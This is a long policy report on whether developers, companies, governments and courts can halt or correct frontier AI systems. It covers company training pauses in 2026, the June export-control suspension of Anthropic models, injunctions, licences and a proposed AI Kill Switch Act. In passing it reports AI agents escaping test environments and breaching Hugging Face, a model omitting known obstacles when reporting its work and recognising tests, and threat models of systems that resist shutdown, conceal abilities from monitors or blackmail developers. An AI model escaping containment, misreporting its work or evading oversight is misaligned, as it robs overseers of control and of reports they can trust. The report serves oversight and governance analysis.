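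OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the shelving. It is unclear from press reports whether the model is GPT-6.1 with more training or came from a separate training run. Its behavior had changed in the intended direction in at least one respect. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, OpenAI warns in its developer guide that the model may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear.

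OpenAI's safety report, quoted at length in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. After seven weeks of work, OpenAI seems to have ended up roughly where it had been in early September, but with a more capable model and somewhat less reason to trust the tests.

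### Copies that the developer does not hold

Retraining changes only the copies a developer applies it to. A developer can retrain every copy of a closed model, which it keeps on machines it controls, although OpenAI overlooked one version when it shut down a model family in July. A developer of an open-weight model, whose weights it publishes for anyone to download, can retrain only its own copy. It can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. It can also take the original down, but people who have already downloaded it can keep running, copying and retraining it.

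No developer could have cut off Hugging Face's access to the open model it used to investigate the July breach, and no developer could cut off someone running a dangerous open model. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, conclude that the spread of weights could make it impossible to control a model. They list two inventions that might preserve some control after release: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses. They rate both at their lowest level of readiness, which is for ideas without a working prototype.

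The most capable models are mostly closed, but estimates from late 2025 and early 2026 put open models between three months and a year behind, depending on the tests. If the lag stays that short, a developer that removes a dangerous ability from its closed model may gain less than a year before people can download another model with the same ability.

### How long these levers last

While a system is contained, all four levers can work if somebody has noticed the fault. The GPT-4o rollback, the shelving of GPT-6.1 and the experiments by Chen and colleagues support this, though none of them involved a model that resisted correction. Retraining may fail even in this phase if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Restricting or withdrawing the model is then safer, because neither depends on fixing it.

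Once a system is out of scope, its developer can still restrict or withdraw every copy, as OpenAI eventually did in July. Retraining is too slow to interrupt an attack that takes hours, so it is mainly useful for preventing the next one. After copies have spread, the developer can change only those it still holds. Deleting those could be a mistake, because investigators might need them to predict how the other copies will behave. An entrenched system could also use threats to keep the developer from acting. Experience with open weights supports the claim that developers can't change copies they no longer hold, but no misaligned system is known to have spread in this way. The claim about entrenched systems is supported only by argument.

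In the gradual scenario, the GPT-4o case shows that rollback works while people are still adopting AI. Once they depend on it, rollback and retraining should remain usable for longer than withdrawal, because they leave users with a working service. For example, if a hospital can no longer schedule operations without AI, its supplier can still replace a faulty model overnight, but withdrawing the model would halt the operations.

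The larger problem is that there may be no faulty model to replace. Suppose hospitals, banks and ministries use dozens of models from different companies, and every model does what its users ask. If one developer retrained its model to hand more decisions back to people, customers who found this inconvenient could switch to a competitor. Sienicki and Sienicki point to remedies such as effective decision rights and options for replacing a system. These belong to the institutions, and a developer cannot train them into a model.

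Under delegation, officials rely on AI to judge whether retraining has worked, so an error in the tests could mislead the regulator as well as the developer. Under displacement, developers might still be able to retrain every model they own, but better-behaved models would not by themselves make firms and states need people's work or taxes again. No event or study has tested these arguments for dependence and the two phases after it.

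## Will a company halt its own model when halting costs money?

A developer can stop a training run or hold back a release within hours, but only if somebody at the company is willing to give the order. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing in autumn 2026 that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. It also disclosed that it had recently delayed training a new model for more than a month.

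### Who can give the order

At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the chief executive can stop a training run or a release as an ordinary business decision. The companies differ in who could force a halt if the chief executive didn't want one.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Under an October 2025 restructuring, that nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the business. The business is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to hold back a model, even one within the company's own risk limits. The restructuring terms spell out this power for releases but are less explicit about training and internal testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal test.

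The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in the restructuring because they oversee charities. In return for not opposing it, they obtained written commitments from OpenAI. These include the committee's power and a rule that directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security. The attorneys general could sue if OpenAI broke these commitments, but they have no regular part in deciding whether a particular run goes ahead, and a lawsuit would probably outlast the run.

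Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, has been listed on Nasdaq since November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes how it divides control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot decide alone. Public shareholders have the remaining 49.9 percent, so those who dislike a halt cannot outvote the founders.

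The trust has less power to impose a halt than its board majority suggests. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly and would have to persuade its directors to act or replace them with others who would. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust directly elects only three of the seven directors. It nominates a fourth, but needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* says the founders can overrule the trust if enough employees vote with them. The structure therefore seems better at protecting founders who want to halt from impatient investors than at forcing unwilling founders to halt.

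Google and Meta have no comparable trust or foundation. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, holds about three fifths of the votes there. He can halt any Meta model, and shareholders cannot outvote him if he refuses to. Both companies have published safety frameworks that describe risks they would not accept, but they apply these frameworks themselves.

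### The OpenAI board in November 2023

OpenAI's board once used its formal power against the chief executive and lost within five days. On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit board's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal right to dismiss him and no duty to make money for investors. But Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars and supplied the company's computing power, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. By late Tuesday OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

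OpenAI's board had not tried to stop a model, although the crisis is often described as safety losing to money. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. The crisis still matters for halts because the board could do little with its legal power once the staff and the main supplier were ready to leave. A board that ordered a long and expensive halt could face the same threat. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring put the foundation's rights in writing, but it did not prevent employees from resigning.

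### The halts of 2026

Several of the 2026 halts affected only one stage of a model's development. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success.

| Company and date | Trigger | What it halted | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
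| Anthropic, February | The ability of its Mythos model to attack software | General release | Access for selected users | About four months |
| OpenAI, August | The breach at Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for upcoming products, and its largest planned run | Preparation of GPT-6 Astra for release | Two weeks; the largest run waited until August 28 |
| Anthropic, August | Models had reached outside systems during badly configured tests | Riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Other training | Several weeks |
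| Meta, by September | Safety and security concerns | Release of a Muse model | Other development | Unclear |
| OpenAI, September 20 | A research model gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | Service to customers, and security tests | 11 days |
| OpenAI, late September | GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on safety tests | The planned October release | Work on the underlying model | Not released; GPT-6.2 followed seven weeks later |
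| Anthropic, November | No incident; a higher standard for security and alignment | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller research, and releases of other models | At least six weeks |

OpenAI announced the first of its pauses on August 18. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also shifting resources toward safety. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later told an interviewer that the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

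The length of the September pause comes from OpenAI's own statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to work on escaping from its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, barred internet access, decided for itself when it was safe to continue, and resumed on October 1. METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups had not verified the repairs to those weaknesses when OpenAI disclosed the restart, three weeks after it happened.

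### What a six-week delay costs

Amodei calls Anthropic's delay substantial because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead.

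A lead is valuable because customers move quickly to new models. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter it reported came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Many bills also continue during a halt. Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is $5 billion to $7 billion every six weeks. The chips can still serve customers or run smaller experiments during a halt, so only part of this money is wasted. With about $131 billion on hand in June, Anthropic could survive a halt much longer than six weeks. The main risk is losing its place to a competitor.

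That loss would not show up until 2027, when starting pretraining in January instead of November would delay a model's release. The delay is therefore unlikely to explain any gains Google made in users or benchmark rankings in late 2026. Such gains would depend on the models available at the time, and Anthropic was still releasing new ones. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* lists Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9.

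The stock market doesn't provide a clear measure of the cost either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on November 30, the day Amodei announced the delay. But MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, so index funds had to buy it regardless of the news. The delayed release of Mythos is probably a better guide. Amodei wrote in October that by holding it back from February to June, Anthropic had likely given up a significant part of a several-month lead.

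People disagree about whether these costs make it irrational for a lab to stop alone. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who writes that the labs feel locked into a prisoner's dilemma in which all of them might be better off going slower, but each loses by slowing down alone. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denies that they are in one. He thinks the situation is now so dangerous that a lab should stop even if the others don't, and that doing so would make it easier for them to stop too.

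Some rough numbers show where the two disagree. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley imagines a lab that sees an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly itself, and 60 percent if a rival does. If it stops and nobody follows, the chance falls by 20 points. Now suppose, as a further assumption, that a joint halt would raise the chance to 95 percent. If *p* is the probability that the rivals follow, stopping is the better bet when

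*95p + 60(1 − p) > 80*

which requires *p* to be above about 57 percent. If the lab's confidence in its own work fell from 80 to 65 percent, a probability of about 14 percent would be enough. Hammond and Irving could accept the same formula and still disagree, because one of them thinks the work is more dangerous or expects rivals to be more willing to follow.

### From a pledge to a choice

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its ability to build larger models outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. It dropped that promise from the version of its policy that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This matches Hammond's reasoning that a company that pauses alone while a close rival carries on gives up its lead and may achieve little.

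Nine months later Anthropic delayed a model in a race that Amodei describes as close, so it seems to have done more than its policy required. But it had also replaced a public rule with a decision it makes case by case. When a company makes a promise with a stated condition, outsiders can at least point out that the condition has been met.

In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, quoted their companies' earlier promises and demanded a pause. OpenAI had said in 2025 that if a model reached a "critical" level of capability, it would halt further development until strong safeguards were in place. The month Sanders wrote, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level in cybersecurity. It locked the model down, strengthened its safeguards and began releasing it on September 3. OpenAI may well have kept its promise, but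 it also decided for itself when the safeguards were strong enough.

### Can companies stop, or only slow down?

Companies halted their own models in 2026, which disproves the simplest version of the competitive argument, that no company can afford to stop. Anthropic delayed its next flagship model although no incident had forced it to. It also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work, mainly from the teams for pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models, and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It plans to extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. OpenAI shelved a model it had been about to sell.

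Sceptics reply that outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date in November or will see the day training begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and was using its chips for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. The best evidence against that suspicion is that Anthropic disclosed what was probably the same delay in its prospectus. A false statement there would expose it to legal action, so it most likely did postpone something.

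A real delay can still make little difference to the overall pace of AI development. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still achieve in a year what used to take about 21 months, and Anthropic stopped only the pretraining of one model.

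In each of these halts, the company held back a model, a training run or an internal activity. None of the halts withdrew a model that customers were already paying for. Anthropic did withdraw one in June 2026, but under a government order. The halts are therefore good evidence that companies will give up some future revenue for a few weeks or months, but they provide no evidence yet that companies would voluntarily give up revenue they already have.

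### Making rivals stop too

Amodei doesn't want the decision left to companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law prevents this. Finally, the democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Researchers can learn this from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

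*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, set out five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess a frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or releasing it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models and audit the companies, and officials could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Safety standards would rise with a model's abilities. Finally, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.

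The waiting period is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without people involved, and to give researchers time to study each model first. It also weakens the competitive argument, because if every lab has to wait 60 days, none falls behind another by waiting, although a lab outside the law's reach could still catch up. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait. Safety and security research is exempt, so for now the company itself decides which work counts as safety research and which as making models more capable.

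Altman agreed in September that the frontier needed pacing, but said that companies should not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work will be safe, before any reinforcement learning run it expects to make a model significantly more capable. Altman and Brockman go further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, and propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that they want these limits to evolve and the industry to share safety standards. Such a limit would need a measure of capability that rival companies accept, and someone other than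 the companies to apply the limit.

Hammond suggests using Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act, which would be faster than passing a new statute. It lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies and protect those companies from some antitrust claims. The labs could use such an agreement to share safety practices, pay for independent checks and coordinate slowdowns. Hammond acknowledges that it would leave out Chinese companies.

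Others think both companies are proposing too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, much longer than the US lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China the United States is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks it can be, or how he would notice if he were wrong. thezvi also finds that the labs promised evaluators full access but haven't given it, partly to protect trade secrets. Without that access,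 evaluators can't reliably confirm that a halt has happened.

### Where company decisions stop working

The events of 2026 show that some developers will halt a contained system for weeks or months. No event has tested whether a developer would halt one for a year, or withdraw its main product without being ordered to. Once a system is out of scope, the damage gives the company a stronger reason to act. OpenAI's August and September pauses support this, although both came after the models had got out. After copies have spread, a halt has the same limited reach as retraining. For the entrenched phase, Anthropic's prospectus lists possible blackmail by uncontrolled models as a business risk. The conclusions about these last two phases are based on argument rather than on events.

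In the gradual scenario, a company can still halt its own models during adoption, but customers can move to a rival within days, so the halt does little to slow overall adoption. This is an inference from how quickly customers take up new models. Under dependence, more revenue is at stake, and the company may also depend on its own product. METR's researchers attribute much of Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI, so halting internal use would slow Anthropic's safety work too.

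OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay in which the author speaks only for himself, describes how delegation could follow. If people only slow a business down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to hand control to AI systems. The board would still vote, but on information that AI systems had prepared. Under displacement, the company would no longer need its employees, so they could not bring back a dismissed chief executive, as they did in 2023, or make one halt the model. No event or study has yet tested these arguments about dependence and the phases after it.

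## Can governments and courts order a stop?

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to take two of the world's most capable AI models offline in a single day. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Officials reportedly gave the company 90 minutes. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew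 both models from everyone.

The government said it feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models (get around their safeguards). It cited a demonstrated method but, according to Perez, disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do much the same, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in a statute.

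The models came back in stages. After two weeks, officials let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic promised to give federal officials early access to future models for testing.

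This is good evidence that a government can stop a cooperative company within hours. Anthropic knew which machines ran the models, could cut off access to them, and obeyed an order it thought mistaken. It is much weaker evidence about stopping a misaligned system. The models were not acting against anyone, and the order, as Anthropic described it, restricted who could use them. It did not require the company to delete the weights or stop training. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available, so most customers probably lost little. The stop was also complete partly by accident, because a company that checked its users' passports could have kept serving Americans.

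The government obtained another delay that month without an order when it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied under protest, although its testing agreements with the government were voluntary.

### Injunctions

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing something. A private person needs standing to seek one from a US federal court, which means a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant causes and the court can remedy. A general fear of AI isn't enough. A government agency can sue if a statute authorises it to.

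The applicant then has to show four things:

1. They will probably win the case.
2. They will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. That harm outweighs the harm the order would do to the defendant.
4. The order serves the public interest.

The U.S. Supreme Court held in 2008 that a possibility of irreparable harm is not enough for a preliminary injunction, which is a court order issued before trial. This makes it hard to get a court to stop a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, especially because the company usually holds most of the evidence.

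In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours or days, if necessary without hearing the other side. It normally lasts up to 14 days, though the judge can extend it. A preliminary injunction can follow and last until the end of the case, which may take years. LinkedIn and a company that copied data from its site fought in court for more than five years over whether LinkedIn could block the company's access.

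Courts can act against people nobody can identify. In April 2011 the US Justice Department sued 13 unknown defendants behind Coreflood, a program that had infected a very large number of computers to steal from their owners. A federal judge in Connecticut let the government replace the criminals' control servers with its own and send infected machines in the United States a command to stop running the program. This could work because Coreflood regularly contacted a server for instructions. Copies of an AI system that ran independently on each machine might not need to contact one.

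A legal order can also cover the model itself. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, found that the photo company Everalbum had trained face recognition models on users' pictures without proper consent. It ordered the company to delete the models as well as the data. But the FTC relied on Everalbum's own sworn statement that it had deleted them. Perez notes that an outsider can't easily confirm this, since people can copy a model's weights quickly and disguise them with further training.

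### Licences

A regulator that has issued a licence can usually suspend it without first winning a lawsuit. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless-taxi permits on October 24, 2023, three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian.

Aviation regulators have acted faster and on less evidence. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, China grounded the model the next day and the US Federal Aviation Administration did so on March 13, before anyone had formally established the cause. The US ban had no end date and lasted 20 months. Each aircraft could fly again only after its operator made the corrections the agency specified. Under such a rule, the company bears the burden of proof, which in an injunction case falls on the person seeking the stop.

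US companies need no federal licence to train or release a frontier model, so regulators have no licence to suspend. President Trump's executive order on advanced AI, published a week before the June directive, says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence. In China, by contrast, authorities can order a provider to suspend a generative AI service, but Perez points out that China designed those rules to control information and that none of them deals with interrupting a system that is acting on its own.

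### Emergency statutes

Several US laws let officials act first and argue later. They differ in what kind of threat they cover.

Export-control law regulates the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, including those inside the country. The Commerce Department can require a licence for a particular item by writing directly to the company, without first issuing a public rule. Congress has also exempted such decisions from most of the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court. The government described the June directive as an export control but never published it or its exact legal basis. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, calls it the first known use of this power against a particular frontier model.

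The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate scarce materials and services. Congress wrote it mainly to get things made, so it is a doubtful basis for halting a training run. Sanctions law lets the president freeze property and block transactions after declaring an emergency, but the threat must come largely from abroad, so the law is easier to use against a foreign company than an American one. The Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to close or take over communications facilities in wartime, but how far this power extends to the internet is unsettled.

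A South Korean law addresses the problem more directly. The head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. They must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez thinks this power might not work in a real emergency because it is spread over the whole central government, with no dedicated body to exercise it.

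The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasting group, claims that the US government could already require its companies to slow AI development. The events of June partly support this. An order barring foreign nationals from a model still in development could slow the work considerably, since many AI researchers are foreign. But export controls would be a weaker basis for ordering every US company to train more slowly, because training a model at home with American staff exports nothing. The government could probably slow development for some weeks through existing law and informal pressure. A slowdown lasting years would be much safer from legal challenge if Congress passed a statute for it.

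### How often someone stops a harmful system

Perez's incident survey, which found no stop about 80 percent of the time, also shows who stopped the systems in the other cases. He took his reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses. Two language models from rival companies separately classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and, if nothing did, whether anything could have. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental. He settled disagreements between the models by rules fixed in advance and decided the cases on physical harm and autonomous systems himself.

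The system was stopped in 241 of the remaining 1,213 incidents. Companies withdrew it in 76 cases, officials ordered a halt in 58, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut it off in 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had a way to stop the system but did not use it. In the other 632, a stop would have been feasible, but either the legal authority or the technology was missing. Which one was missing depended strongly on the kind of harm.

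| Kind of harm | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Share that was legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

A new law would therefore help most with harms such as fraud or biased scoring, where somebody could already switch the system off but nobody had the power to order it. For systems that acted on their own, the technology to switch them off was missing in 30 of 35 cases. Only six of those 30 cases involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots, so the finding is weak evidence about agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

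Some of these results depend on how Perez defined his categories. He classed deepfakes and other harms from AI-generated content as legal gaps, although he also recorded that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. A reader who gave that more weight would class many of these cases as technical gaps. What counts as a stop is also debatable. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its driverless tests after a fatal crash, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one ran into a child. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80 percent of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 percent. The database probably also misses many successful stops, because people rarely report harms that were prevented. The general pattern, that institutions stop harmful systems more often than switches do, seems more reliable than any single percentage.

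Perez then examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. Only the EU act, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a running system. The others mostly suspend a service or someone's right to use it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary and contains no stop provision. It covers internal controls and outside auditors.

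### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order a stop, which US law now lacks. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach.

The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down entirely.

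The department could issue an emergency order once it determined, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of four things had happened:

- Someone or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
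- It concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Orders would have to be proportionate. When writing its rules, the department would have to consider graduated measures: slowing the system, disabling one ability, suspending it, shutting it down, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance itself, which goes further than the FTC did with Everalbum.

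The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington. Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the higher fine for some time if it thought the model was worth it. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue.

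The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out, an incident counts only if it occurs outside structured testing, and the Hugging Face attack began inside a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that the exemption no longer applied, because the bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. But an unreleased model would still not meet the bill's customer and revenue requirements. The department could change those two requirements when it updated its definitions, but Congress would have to change the testing exemption, because it is in a definition the bill doesn't let the department update.

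The June order against Anthropic probably wouldn't have met the bill's conditions either, since the government had cited only a way around the safeguards. Existing export-control powers may therefore be easier to use than the new power would be, though they protect the company less.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, 2026. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on January 3, after which its sponsors would have to introduce it again. He will then be in the leadership of a new House majority, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

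### What the European Commission can do

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model, then require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, that is up to $1.5 billion, or 75 days of fines at the highest rate in the US bill. As of October 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had ordered a developer to restrict or recall a model.

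The power covers only the European market, so a developer could withdraw a model from Europe and keep running it elsewhere. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring, to have a stop button or something similar. Companies must meet that requirement, and Perez finds that no public authority has the power to use the button. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

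### Objections to a legal kill switch

A government could use the power to order a stop to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic had reason to worry about this in June. Earlier in the year, the Department of Defense had declared the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove notes that the possibility of another shutdown was a risk to Anthropic's plans to sell shares.

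Courts provide some protection against misuse. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's designation, and in March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked it. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling concerned an order to stop a model, but they show that judges are willing to examine the government's reasons and can reach different results. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a judge blocked a six-month halt to deepwater drilling because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. Officials then replaced the halt with a second one that had the same effect. An AI company might win a similar case if the government halted every frontier model based on evidence about one.

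Officials can misuse the power even without a statute, as the June directive showed. A statute with published conditions, a report to Congress and a right of appeal would probably restrain them more than the present arrangement. But the conditions would need to be narrower than the bill's, because software often does things its developers did not intend, and an official could call almost any malfunction a loss-of-control scenario.

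Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a stop, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. An agent may depend on one company's model, another's cloud service and a customer's passwords, and each of these parties can stop only part of what the agent does. Perez would give authority to several of them. British railways used a similar arrangement in the 19th century, when drivers, guards and gatekeepers all carried small explosive charges to place on the track as a danger signal. A driver who heard one go off and saw no further signal had to assume danger. This worked partly because a needless stop usually caused only a delay.

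A legal kill switch could also create false confidence. If people believe the government can shut down any dangerous model, they may accept riskier models. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that capable models may resist being switched off. The bill requires companies to maintain the ability to shut a system down, but doesn't itself require them to rehearse it. Regular drills with outside observers would be a reasonable answer, since they would show whether the switch works before anyone has to rely on it, though not whether it works on copies the company doesn't know about.

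### Where legal orders stop working

Legal orders work best on a contained system whose developer is known and obeys the law. The June suspension is direct evidence for this, although it involved no misaligned model. Their main weakness in this phase is that officials usually depend on the company to tell them something is wrong. Once a system is out of scope, an order can still reach its developer, but the victim may be in another country and may not know which developer to name. Australia learned of the access to its Medicare portal 12 weeks afterwards, so no Australian official could have ordered OpenAI to stop before then.

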